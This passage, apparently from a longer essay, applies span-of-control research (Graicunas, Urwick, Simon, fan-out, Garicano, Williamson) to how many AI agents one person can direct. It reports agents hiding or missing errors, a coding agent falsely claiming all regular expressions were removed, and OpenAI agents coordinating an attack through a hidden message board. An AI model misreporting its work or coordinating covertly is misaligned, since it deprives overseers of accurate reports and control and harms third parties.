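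Exponential growth does not set a limit on the number of subordinates, though. Graicunas got his limit by assuming that one person can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, but those are the numbers for four subordinates, so he had assumed the answer. He had some support from experience, since armies had long kept spans small and the president of General Electric wanted only four or five people reporting to him. His theoretical support for a ceiling of about this size was that most people can repeat back no more than six digits. The popular advice to have seven subordinates, plus or minus two, has a similar origin. *How many direct reports is too many?* (Leth, 2026) traces it to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller about remembering digits, tones and words, which had nothing to do with organisations.

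### From a count to a rule

The rule that a manager should lead only a few people is older than Graicunas's count. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that the average brain can handle between three and six other brains. He reckoned that a man with two branch heads under him would not have enough to do, three would keep him fairly busy, and six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. He recommended groups of three near the top of an organisation and six near the bottom, because a group can be larger when each member has less responsibility. As a bad example, he cited a politician who took over munitions, allowed 17 subchiefs direct access to him and nearly died of overwork.

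Urwick turned Graicunas's count into a rule for managers. *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972) quotes his rule that nobody can directly supervise more than "five, or at the most, six subordinates whose work interlocks." The limit applies only to interlocking work, and Graicunas had also accepted larger groups when subordinates' work did not overlap. He pointed out that the general in command of a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

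Urwick used the same condition to defend his rule against the case of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, whose organisation chart showed 100 buyers reporting to one manager. He replied that the manager had four assistants, so each supervisor had about 20 buyers, and that every buyer was responsible for a separate type of goods. Twenty is still more than three times his limit, so his defence depends on the buyers' work being separate. In *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974), Urwick went further and exempted the lowest level of supervision in business, because workers there repeat the same operation and are controlled through individual output figures.

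Other writers often left the condition out. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) set out the accepted principles of management in order to attack them, and described this one as limiting direct subordinates to a small number, "say six". That version is easy to refute because it treats six people designing one machine the same as six people selling shoes in different towns.

### Possible relationships and extra levels

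Rogers points out that Graicunas counted possible relationships and ignored how often they arise and how demanding they are. Most of the groups in the formula never meet. A manager with 12 subordinates would need over 1,000 hours to hold one 15-minute meeting with every possible group of two or more. Better training, clear policies and delegation can also reduce the number of relationships that need the manager's attention.

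A manager does not know in advance which relationships will cause trouble. That is some reason to count the cross relationships, since any two people whose work interlocks may have made incompatible assumptions. But it gives very little reason to count a particular group of seven people who will never meet as a group.

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, raised a different objection. He compared the principle to a proverb, because an equally plausible principle contradicts it: a matter should pass through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it. He illustrated this with two proposals for a small health department, each of which sounds sensible on its own. In the first, all eleven employees report to an overloaded health officer, so the department should appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the second, the department already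 has both, but they delay decisions and spend their time on administration, so it should abolish their posts and let nine people report to the health officer.

The conflict gets worse in a large organisation. When people in different branches need a decision, the question has to go up to their first common superior and the answer has to come back down. Narrow spans add levels to that route and require more managers. In *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, Meier and Bohte (2003) calculate that an organisation with 600 workers needs 202 supervisors in five layers if each supervisor leads four people, but 150 in four layers if each leads five.

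Simon also complained that supporters of narrow spans had suggested three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining how they chose the number. The complaint is a fair one to make about Graicunas, who explained why a manager's burden grows but only assumed the point at which it becomes too much.

Urwick answered the critics in 1956. According to Nickols, he accepted that flat organisations save money and give more responsibility to lower levels, but thought that the confusion and indecision under an overstretched boss often outweighed these benefits. Some companies deliberately gave a boss more people than he could supervise closely. After the Second World War, for example, Sears put 13 regional vice-presidents directly under its president so that they would have to make their own decisions.

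In effect, Simon and Urwick disagreed about which of two drawbacks was larger, and neither had measured them. Meier and Bohte found that almost nobody had tested the principle before Simon attacked it, and that the few later studies were mostly descriptive.

### How many people managers actually lead

Many managers ignored the rule. Rogers cites a 1951 American Management Association survey in which 55 of 100 large companies had nine or more executives reporting to the president, and one president had 24.

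In Joan Woodward's study of more than 200 British industrial firms, chief executives had a median of six subordinates, and some had as many as 12. First-line supervisors in mass-production firms had an average of 50, and some had 90. Spans therefore widened towards the bottom, as Hamilton had advised. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* derives the same pattern from a mathematical model of costs, in which the difference between levels shrinks as saving time becomes more important than saving wages. It cites evidence that armies, where cost is secondary, have more uniform spans than businesses.

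Leth cites research by Gary Neilson and Julie Wulf in which the average chief executive's span of control rose from about five in the mid-1980s to nearly ten two decades later. The increase came from companies removing layers of management and cutting budgets, not from any new finding about human attention.

More recent Gallup figures, reported in Harter's *Span of Control*, put the average American manager's team at 12.1 people in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% larger than in 2013. But the median manager still has only five or six, close to the old rule. The average is higher because 13% of managers lead 25 or more people, while 37% lead fewer than five.

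A few companies are going much further. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta's applied AI engineering division has 50 employees for each manager. Gallup recommends that managers give each employee meaningful feedback every week, in a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes. With 50 employees, that would take 12.5 to 25 hours a week.

None of this shows which span works best, because companies can widen spans to save money and discover the damage later, or keep them narrow out of habit.

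### What makes a span workable

Woodward studied three types of firm: those that made single items to order, those that mass-produced goods, and those that ran continuous processes such as chemical production. Within each type, the successful firms had similar spans of control, which suggested that a firm should stay close to the norm for its kind of work.

Meier and Bohte tested this idea in 678 Texas school districts, using data from 1994 to 1997. The districts averaged 13.8 teachers per school administrator and 2.4 school administrators per central office administrator. Districts with spans close to what their circumstances predicted had slightly worse test scores. Wider spans at both levels went with higher scores, even after adjustments for students' race and income, teachers' pay and experience, class size and spending.

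The effect was small: ten extra teachers per administrator went with about one extra point in the average score, while the model's typical error was about seven points. Wide spans may also be a result of good performance rather than a cause, because districts with few problems may need fewer administrators.

Narrow spans also had better results in two other studies. In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*, supervisors with fewer subordinates achieved better coordination among them, which improved flight departure performance. El-Khalil and El-Kassar (2016), in *Managing span of control efficiency and effectiveness*, examined assembly plants run by the Big Three American carmakers. As spans widened, first-time quality got worse, the plants lost more production and injury rates rose.

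Urwick's condition could reconcile these results. Teachers mostly work alone in their own classrooms, while car assembly workers and the people who get an aircraft away on time depend on one another minute by minute. But this explanation comes after the fact and rests on three studies that measured different things. Woodward's mass-production firms are also a problem for it, because many of them had assembly lines and very wide spans. Perhaps managers in those firms had less coordinating to do because the line fixed the order and pace of the work.

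The Texas data also give some idea of when managers need narrow spans. School administrators supervised fewer teachers where staff had more varied roles, where students were more diverse and where more teachers left each year. They supervised more where teachers had more experience. (Larger districts had wider spans too, probably because their staff could specialise.)

Rogers describes how Lockheed's missile and space division turned a similar list into a scoring system. A manager's score depended on how alike the subordinates' jobs were, how far apart they worked, how complex the work was, and how much direction, coordination and planning it needed. Having an assistant lowered the score. A middle manager with the highest score could have four or five subordinates, one with the lowest could have eight to eleven, and a first-line supervisor could have about twice as many. Lockheed's analysts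 tested the system on real cases but still relied on judgement to choose the factors. Wherever the company applied the system, spans widened and it needed fewer people.

Managers also differ in how wide a span they will keep. Sears wanted wide spans in its shops, but some store managers kept appointing intermediate supervisors. The company swapped them with managers who delegated freely, hoping the newcomers would keep the spans wide. The newcomers did remove the extra supervisors, but the managers they replaced appointed intermediate supervisors again at their new stores.

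Managers who do their own work have less time to manage. Gallup found that 97% of managers do some work besides managing, and that the median manager spends 40% of their time on it. Those who spend more tend to lead smaller teams, and the more people they lead, the less engaged they are. A director who writes the evaluation code while agents write the rest may well have less time to manage, too. IZA World of Labor's economics review, *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?*, concludes that no universal rule can apply because firms' structures are so diverse.

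### The count applied to agents

In the running example, four agents write the code and up to forty run the variations. Graicunas's formula gives very different totals for the two stages:

| Relationship | Formula | 4 agents writing code | 40 agents running variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct single | n | 4 | 40 |
| Cross | n(n − 1) | 12 | 1,560 |
| Direct group | n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) | 28 | About 22 trillion |

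Graicunas thought most managers could handle four subordinates, so a team of four coding agents is at his limit. Forty agents would be far too many by his full formula, but he would probably have exempted them, because each agent runs a variation that doesn't depend on the others. They also fit Urwick's later exemption for repetitive work, since each variation produces an error rate that the researcher can compare with the rest.

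The direct single relationships remain, because every agent can ask questions and produces a result, but their personal side mostly disappears. Leth argues that managers of large teams first lose track of how each person is doing, because software follows the project but not the people. A director does not have to know whether an agent is bored or ready for promotion, and does not need Gallup's weekly conversations. However, agents' work needs more checking than an experienced colleague's. Sears could leave its vice-presidents alone because they knew the business. An agent whose director is too busy to answer may guess, and a wrong guess about the data set can spoil a whole variation.

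Cross relationships among people involve both what colleagues think of one another and how their work fits together. Among agents, they mostly involve only how the work fits together. In the running example, the training code and the evaluation code both rely on the data code and the model code, so at least four of the six pairs of agents have to agree on something. The forty variations don't depend on one another, but they all use the same evaluation code, so the researcher has to watch that one file rather than 1,560 cross relationships.

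A shared record can also do some of a manager's monitoring. The lead agent in the thousand-agent Fermat run had 999 helpers, which makes 997,002 cross relationships by Graicunas's count. The lead could not have tracked them all, and did not need to, because the database and Lean did most of the tracking. When software does this, the count is not much use for predicting a lead's workload.

The group relationships change most. Graicunas included them because people perform for an audience, side with friends and compete with rivals. These motives mostly don't apply to agents. A director can also talk to each agent in a separate context window that has no information about the others, which makes the group term zero.

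Some of it returns when agents read one another's messages. The teams that Pappu and colleagues tested, for example, compromised with their experts, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. But an agent's behaviour depends on the text in its context window, so the director has to consider what each agent has read, which is much less work than considering every possible group among forty agents.

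Agents can also open channels that no manager planned. Anderson describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another company through a hidden message board. A director who relies on agents being separate therefore has to make sure they cannot write to the same places.

If the group term is zero, Graicunas's formula gives much smaller totals. The total is n + n(n − 1), or n², when every agent's work interlocks with every other's, and n when none of it does. Graicunas assumed that a manager could handle 44 relationships. By that standard, a director could lead 44 agents whose work is separate but only six whose work all interlocks, because six agents create 36 relationships and seven create 49.

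These numbers are only illustrative, because the ceiling of 44 was an assumption about people and the count doesn't reflect how demanding each relationship is. The researcher takes ten minutes to check one variation, so if 44 separate agents each finished one, checking them all would take more than seven hours.

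## How many agents one person can direct

Most directors would run out of time for seven hours of checking long before they had trouble managing 44 relationships. Researchers who study people operating several robots at once have focused on time rather than relationships, because a robot soon stops or gets lost when its operator ignores it. Their measure is fan-out, the number of semi-autonomous machines one operator can keep usefully busy.

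### The fan-out formula

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time).

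Fan-out is one divided by this share, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

An agent that works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention takes up a seventh of the director's time (5 of every 35 minutes), so one person can direct seven of them. Dividing 30 by 5 and adding one gives the same answer. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the added one in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While one machine works alone, the operator has time to attend to some number of others, here six, and the first machine is then added to that number.

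In the running example, an agent works on a variation for an hour and the researcher takes ten minutes to check it, which also gives a fan-out of seven. If the agents start their next variation during the check instead of waiting for it, six agents are enough. Either way, the researcher checks six results an hour.

The formula assumes that the machines are all alike and work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each machine can be left alone for as long as the operator needs to deal with the others. Even a team of two agents fails this test if the researcher spends an hour reading one agent's evaluation code line by line and the other agent needs help every 30 minutes.

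### Waiting and switching

The basic formula also assumes that the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that a machine may have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They added both waits to the interaction time:

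fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the director in the first example needs two extra minutes to remember what each agent was doing, fan-out drops from 7 to 5.3. If each agent also sits idle for five minutes before the director notices, fan-out drops to 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, most of them with some flying experience, who each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones followed planned routes, and the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds when they were in a queue. Including all the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, which would reduce a fan-out of seven to between 2.3 and 4.5.

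The 36% came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and operators still missed things. In another version, the computer highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people tried each version. Everyone had exactly four drones, so the capacity figures are calculated from the formula and were not tested with more drones.

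Waiting is less serious for agents than for aircraft. A paused agent uses no tokens and cannot crash into anything, so a queue mostly just delays the work. An agent can also send a message when it finishes or gets stuck, but not about a problem it hasn't noticed. In that case, the director is in much the same position as an operator whose drone is flying into a danger area.

Switching between agents is probably harder than switching between robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. They think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. An agent working at the rate of the Fermat agents writes about 35,000 tokens in half an hour, which would take a person well over an hour to read, so the director has to rely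 on a summary, which the agent usually writes.

Software can choose which agent the director should look at next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows the guard whichever cameras detect the most movement, so in a storm it shows trees moving in the wind.

### How many robots people kept busy

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which operators controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood directly measured how many robots one person could use. They gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. They ran competitions in which eight people raced to find ten targets in a series of mazes, with cash prizes for the fastest. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, the next kind bounced off, and the most advanced planned a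 path around any obstacles they could detect.

| Robot | Cluttered maze | Less cluttered maze | Cluttered maze, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Better robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, and a worse display lowered it. Combining better robots with an easier maze had the largest effect, with planning robots in the easier maze allowing six times the fan-out of simple robots in the harder one. Motivation also mattered, since some participants in earlier trials with a fixed payment kept far fewer robots busy than they could have managed.

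Olsen and Wood also varied the robots' speed. People kept 2.5 of the simplest robots busy at the slowest setting but only 0.9 when the robots moved three times as fast, because fast robots reach the next obstacle sooner. A high fan-out therefore doesn't mean that a lot of work gets done. If a new model could finish a variation in six minutes instead of an hour, the researcher's fan-out would fall from 7 to 1.6, and two agents could produce results as fast as the researcher could check them. Faster agents make large teams less useful unless the checks also get faster or the agents take on longer jobs.

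Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck, but this overestimated how long people would leave it. Operators stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, and they set short goals because they didn't trust the robot with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the paper's own model predicts a larger shortfall the more the operator misjudges the robot. A director who gets a better AI model may not direct any more agents until experience shows what it can be left to do.

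### Garicano's exceptions

Robots need attention at fairly regular intervals, but office workers mostly need it when something goes wrong. In a model the economist Luis Garicano built in 2000, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone who knows more, so the expert spends no time on routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, 2023).

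Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, write the limit on the manager's time as

h × n × (1 − F(z)) = 1.

Here n is the number of workers and F(z) is the share of problems that a worker with knowledge z can solve, so 1 − F(z) is the share that workers pass to the manager. h is the fraction of the manager's time that one worker would use by passing on every problem. Each problem passed on takes the manager the same time, whether or not the manager knows the answer.

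Suppose each agent attempts four tasks an hour and escalates 10% of them, and each escalation takes the director six minutes. If an agent escalated everything, it would need 24 minutes an hour, so h is 0.4. At 10% it needs 2.4 minutes, or 4% of the director's time, and the director can lead at most 25 agents. If the director keeps a fifth of the time free, the span is 20. The table shows how this second figure changes:

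| Share of tasks escalated | 3 minutes each | 6 minutes each | 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 5% | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Halving either the length of each exchange or the number of exchanges per agent doubles the number of agents one person can direct. A director can shorten exchanges by requiring agents to send a specific question with the relevant facts and a proposed answer. The director can also add each answer to the shared briefing so that other agents don't ask the same question. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also recommends explicit rules for when an agent should stop and ask and when it should carry on.

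The free time is necessary because questions don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and vary a good deal in length, and agents work on other tasks while waiting for answers, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 24 minutes with 20 agents and well over two hours with 24. Even 20 may be too many. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and by that standard the limit would be 17 agents.

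### When the workers are AI

Ide and Talamàs added AI to Garicano's model. In their model, an AI agent can be a worker that asks a person for help or a solver that answers people's questions. All the agents know the same amount and computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how many agents can work with people.

In the model, AI widens an expert's span only if it is better than the people the expert led before. In the paper's numerical example, h is one half and people's knowledge is spread evenly. The formulas imply that, before AI, the most knowledgeable expert leads about 8.5 of the best human workers. With a basic AI that can solve 42.5% of problems, the same expert leads only 3.5 agents, because the agents need help more often than those workers did. With an advanced AI that solves 85%, the span is about 13.

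The expert earns more in both cases, even with the narrower span, because agents cost less than the people they replace. A researcher who used to lead eight experienced colleagues might manage only four agents and still be better off, so span alone is a poor measure of what a director gains.

The model ranks knowledge on a single scale, so the expert can solve everything a worker can and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets people and machines have different kinds of knowledge. That seems closer to working with agents, which may be better than their director at a programming language but lack information about what the project is for. The director won't be able to answer some of their questions, and those take up time too.

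*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025), a theoretical study of agents that respond to rewards, also includes a cost of supervision. In Ray's model, the best response to changing conditions is to change the number of agents and keep their rewards the same. It is unclear how well this applies to language models, which don't work for pay, but it is another reason to doubt that one team size suits every job.

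### Errors that agents do not report

In Garicano's model, workers always know when they have failed to solve a problem. The main weakness of applying the model to agents is that they often don't know. The calculation counts only the problems that agents report, not the ones they miss or hide.

Suppose 25 agents attempt 100 tasks an hour, escalate 10 of them to the director, and get another 5 wrong without noticing. A more confident model might escalate only 5 and get 10 wrong without noticing. That would halve the director's work, so by the formula the team could double to 50 agents. Those agents would produce 20 unnoticed errors an hour instead of 5, but a director who looked only at the escalations would think the new model was easier to manage.

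*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies systems in which a junior model can pass a task up to a senior one. As confident wrong answers became more common, accuracy fell and the junior model escalated fewer tasks, even though more of them needed escalating.

Agents also report work as finished when it isn't. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a first-hand account from early 2026, describes telling an agent to remove all the regular expressions (text-matching patterns) from a program. The agent left some in and said they were all gone. When asked to compare many pairs of files, Claude Code looked carefully at one or two and then wrote a script to do the rest. The writer began assigning the comparisons five at a time and interrupting the agent whenever a regular expression appeared. Both remedies probably work, but they shorten how long the agent can be left alone.

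A director who wants to catch such errors has to check finished work, and the checks belong in the interaction time. In the example with a 10% escalation rate, each agent finishes 3.6 tasks an hour without help:

| Checks on finished tasks | Director's minutes per agent each hour | Most agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 25 |
| One minute on every task | 6 | 10 |
| Ten minutes on one task in ten | 6 | 10 |
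| Ten minutes on every task | 38.4 | 1.6 |

The checks in the two middle rows take the same time. A quick look at everything will catch obvious failures, such as a missing file, but probably not a plausible wrong answer. Carefully checking a random tenth misses most of the errors, but it lets the director estimate how common errors are and so judge whether it is safe to add agents.

### What directors do now

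The following accounts all come from people who chose to describe their own work, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is usual.

Several people report directing about ten agents. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) quotes a developer called Tibo, who has up to ten running on most days. Tibo estimates switching between tasks 100 times as often as five years ago and says that "by the end of the day my brain is fried." *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge* (Gölles, 2026) describes nine agents with permanent jobs, such as preparing meetings and drafting quotes.

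Gölles has limited both how long the agents wait for answers and how much checking they need. An agent that needs a decision sends a question by chat. If no answer comes within ten minutes, it saves its place and stops, then continues once Gölles replies. The agents can put drafts in Gölles's mailbox, but their account has no permission to send email, so Gölles never has to check whether an agent has written to a customer. If the agents were only instructed not to send email, Gölles would still need to do some checking. For the first seven weeks, all the limits on the agents were instructions like this, which Gölles now calls polite requests.

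Groth, who runs a Mac software company alone, used to carry messages between several agents by hand. Since late August 2026, Groth has mostly talked to one lead agent per project. Ide and Talamàs's model rules out AI at both levels because the upper agent would know no more than the lower one, but Groth uses lead agents to save attention. By October 28, the company's code had received 5,001 commits in two weeks, and one product had merged 662 pull requests (proposed changes) in five days.

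That is about 132 a day. If Groth had spent ten hours a day only on reviewing them, each would have had four and a half minutes, so other agents must have done most of the reviewing. Commits and pull requests measure activity, not quality. Groth reports having become the bottleneck.

Some research and engineering projects have had more agents per person. Carlini ran 16 agents on the C compiler, and one researcher directed dozens on the first Fermat proof. Both had good automatic tests or a proof checker, so they didn't have to do most of the checking themselves.

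### Ten agents or a thousand

Tom Davenport, who writes about how companies use AI, argued in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (September 2026) that human oversight fails above about ten agents. Ten is a sensible guess for general office work or programming. It matches the numbers that Tibo and Gölles report, and the time budget also gives ten if the director spends a minute on each finished task. The match with the time budget is partly luck, since an escalation rate of 20% would have given about seven.

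But ten is hard to defend as a general limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number as an open research question and notes that it depends on the goal, the field and how much reliability matters compared with cost. If a computer checks the results and agents escalate 1% of their tasks, the same budget allows 250 agents. In the second Fermat run, no researcher steered the thousand agents.

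However, the Fermat agents shared one goal, so their director did not have to understand a new problem for each agent. Ten agents on ten unrelated projects could easily be harder to direct than a thousand on one proof, because the director has to recall a different project at every switch. The difficulty of directing agents probably depends more on how many separate decisions reach the director each hour than on how many agents there are.

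The researcher in the running example can use this to choose a team size for the 40 variations. With 40 agents, the last check ends 7 hours and 40 minutes after the start. With six agents, the results arrive six at a time, as fast as the researcher can check them, so the last check ends just as soon. The smaller team has an advantage if the first six results reveal a mistake in the data, because most of the other 34 variations will not have started.

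Adding agents helps only if each check takes less time. If a program recomputed the error rates and flagged anything odd, the researcher might need two minutes to check each result instead of ten. Forty agents would then finish in 2 hours and 20 minutes, including checks, while six would take just over seven hours.

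## Agent leads between the person and the workers

A director who has time for only ten agents can still run a thousand by putting agents in charge of other agents. With a span of ten at each level, the director leads ten agents, they lead a hundred, and the hundred lead a thousand workers. Companies have long grown this way. *Managing the Machine* (Tambe, Gao and colleagues) quotes similar advice to users of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent teams. Because a growing team can overwhelm a single supervisor, users should split it into specialised teams under a hierarchy.

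The 110 leads add only 11% to the number of agents. The larger problem is probably the information they fail to pass on. If each layer passes on 90% of what matters, about 73% gets through all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that losses of this kind limit the size of firms. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. He assumed the losses compound from layer to layer, because people lower down cannot restore what someone above them has garbled.

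His evidence for garbling came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, though the tellers often thought they had kept everything important. A drawing of an owl had become a cat after 18 people had each copied the previous person's sketch.

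Williamson's other reason for control loss was limited attention. An executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new department only by hearing less about the old ones. Control loss would therefore occur even if everyone shared the executive's goals, so having no careers to advance doesn't exempt agents from it.

Narrower spans do not necessarily help. With spans of four, as Graicunas preferred, it takes five layers to reach about a thousand workers. If each layer passes on 90% of what it receives, only 59% reaches the workers. A lead with four workers can give each of them more attention than a lead with ten, but each layer would have to pass on about 94% to match spans of ten. More layers also slow decisions, which was Simon's objection to narrow spans.

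In Williamson's model, a bigger firm still produces more despite control loss, but its costs grow faster than its output. With a span of ten and 90% control at each layer, an extra layer multiplies the wage bill by about ten but useful output by only nine, so costs eventually overtake revenue. The same calculation applies to agents. Suppose a worker that did exactly what the director wanted would produce work worth 1.5 times its cost, and leads cost as much as workers. The best team then has 100 workers under one level of leads, and a team of 1,000 would run at a small loss. If the work were worth twice its cost instead, or if control were 95% at each layer, the best team would have 100,000 workers. The model can therefore show that team size has a limit, but the result is too sensitive to these assumptions to give a useful estimate of that limit.

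Economists have also disputed whether this limit on firm size exists. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, review a model by Qian in which profit keeps rising with size despite control loss. In their own model, reasonable numbers can produce either a limit or no limit. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the limit disappears if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a later mathematical refutation.

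### Losses on the way down and on the way up

Unlike Bartlett's subjects, who worked from memory, an agent can copy text exactly, so a director's brief can reach a thousand workers word for word, however many leads are in between. Each lead still has to write new instructions for its part of the job and may get them wrong, but a worker that also has the original brief has some chance of noticing the mistake.

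Reports are harder to pass on, because the agents at the top cannot read everything the workers write. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the lead as an information bottleneck. If an agent checking a program's security finds a login flaw that matters to the agent checking its design, the lead has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Important details often disappear after several such handoffs. Anthropic still recommends starting with a lead and subagents for most jobs, because this handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination.

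According to *Control loss and Fayol’s gangplanks*, direct ties between people at the same level may limit control loss in human organisations, and they help more when superiors have wide spans. These ties are the gangplanks, named after Henri Fayol, an early writer on management. A shared record gives agents something similar, because the design agent can find the login flaw there without waiting for the lead.

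### How many reports a lead can read

People's spans depend on time and attention. For a lead agent, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, derive a simpler limit from the context window. If the lead can read W tokens and each report has m tokens, it can combine at most W/m reports, rounded down. Longer reports therefore mean fewer workers. The table assumes 100,000 usable tokens:

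| Tokens per report | Workers under one lead | Workers with a second level of leads |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 35,000 | 2 | 4 |

The last row is roughly the amount an agent writes in half an hour at the rate of the Fermat agents. A lead that read all of its workers' output would have a span of two, narrower than any Graicunas recommended. With 500-token reports, its span is far wider than a person's, but each report can cover only a small part of what the worker did.

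This limit applies when a lead combines the reports in one reading. A lead can instead read them in batches and keep notes, which avoids the limit but adds another round of summarising. If software tracks and checks the work, the lead does not need to read every report, which is how one lead could have 999 helpers in the second Fermat run.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, without a context limit, a single lead that read every worker's report could do at least as well as any hierarchy, using the same argument Tran and Kiela made about summaries. In their model, the only reason to add layers is that one agent cannot read everything. Garicano justified managers on the grounds that they know more than their workers. That reason is weaker when leads and workers run the same language model, although a lead may know more about the project.

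### When layers of agents beat one agent

The model's two other constraints are that messages lose information and that similar agents make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues study a yes-or-no question on which each worker does slightly better than guessing. Each lead takes a majority vote among the agents below it and passes the result up.

Let an agent's edge be twice its accuracy minus one, so an agent that is right 55% of the time has an edge of 0.1. When edges are small, each layer multiplies them by

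α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g).

Here g is the gain from a majority vote among independent agents (1.875 for five voters). The correlation ρ is 0 if the agents' errors are independent and approaches 1 as they get closer to always failing together. The reliability γ is 1 if the lead reads every vote correctly and 0.9 if it misreads one in twenty.

The phase transition in the paper's title happens at α = 1. If α is above 1, the edge grows with every layer until it levels off; otherwise it shrinks towards nothing, and a deep enough hierarchy does no better than a coin toss.

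Even a hierarchy that improves on its workers may do worse than one agent given all the tokens. Liu and colleagues write the single agent's edge as proportional to its tokens raised to a power β, and the hierarchy's as proportional to the number of workers raised to a power s, where

s = log α / log b

and b is the number of agents under each lead. For a large enough budget, the hierarchy wins if s is greater than β, as long as its accuracy has not yet levelled off. With five agents under each lead and γ at 0.9, the formulas give:

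| Correlation of errors, ρ | Gain per layer, α | s | The hierarchy can win if doubling one agent's tokens raises its edge by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1.45 | 0.23 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | Below 0 | It cannot win |

However many agents vote under each lead, s cannot exceed one half. If doubling a single agent's tokens raises its edge by 41% or more, no hierarchy of this kind will overtake that agent by growing. Adding workers also stops helping once accuracy levels off, and tokens are then better spent on longer messages or on making the agents less alike.

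Liu and colleagues tested this theory only in simulations that shared its assumptions. Its hierarchy of votes is also unlike much of the work in this area. Forty agents running different variations don't vote on one answer, and a lead with a proof checker needs only one correct proof, even if 999 workers fail. The model is more useful as a warning about adding layers of reviewers. If the reviewers are copies of the worker and share its misunderstandings, a second layer will catch very little that the first missed.

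### Cursor's planners and workers

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin's account of running hundreds of agents on one program. Cursor's engineers started without lead agents because they thought planning ahead would be too rigid when nobody yet knew how best to divide a large project.

The first agents were equals that claimed tasks in a shared file. Each had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not take the same task. Some agents held the lock for too long or never released it, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only about as much work as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

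The engineers then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if another agent had altered the file since the first one read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. They worked for long periods without making progress because none of them took responsibility for a hard problem.

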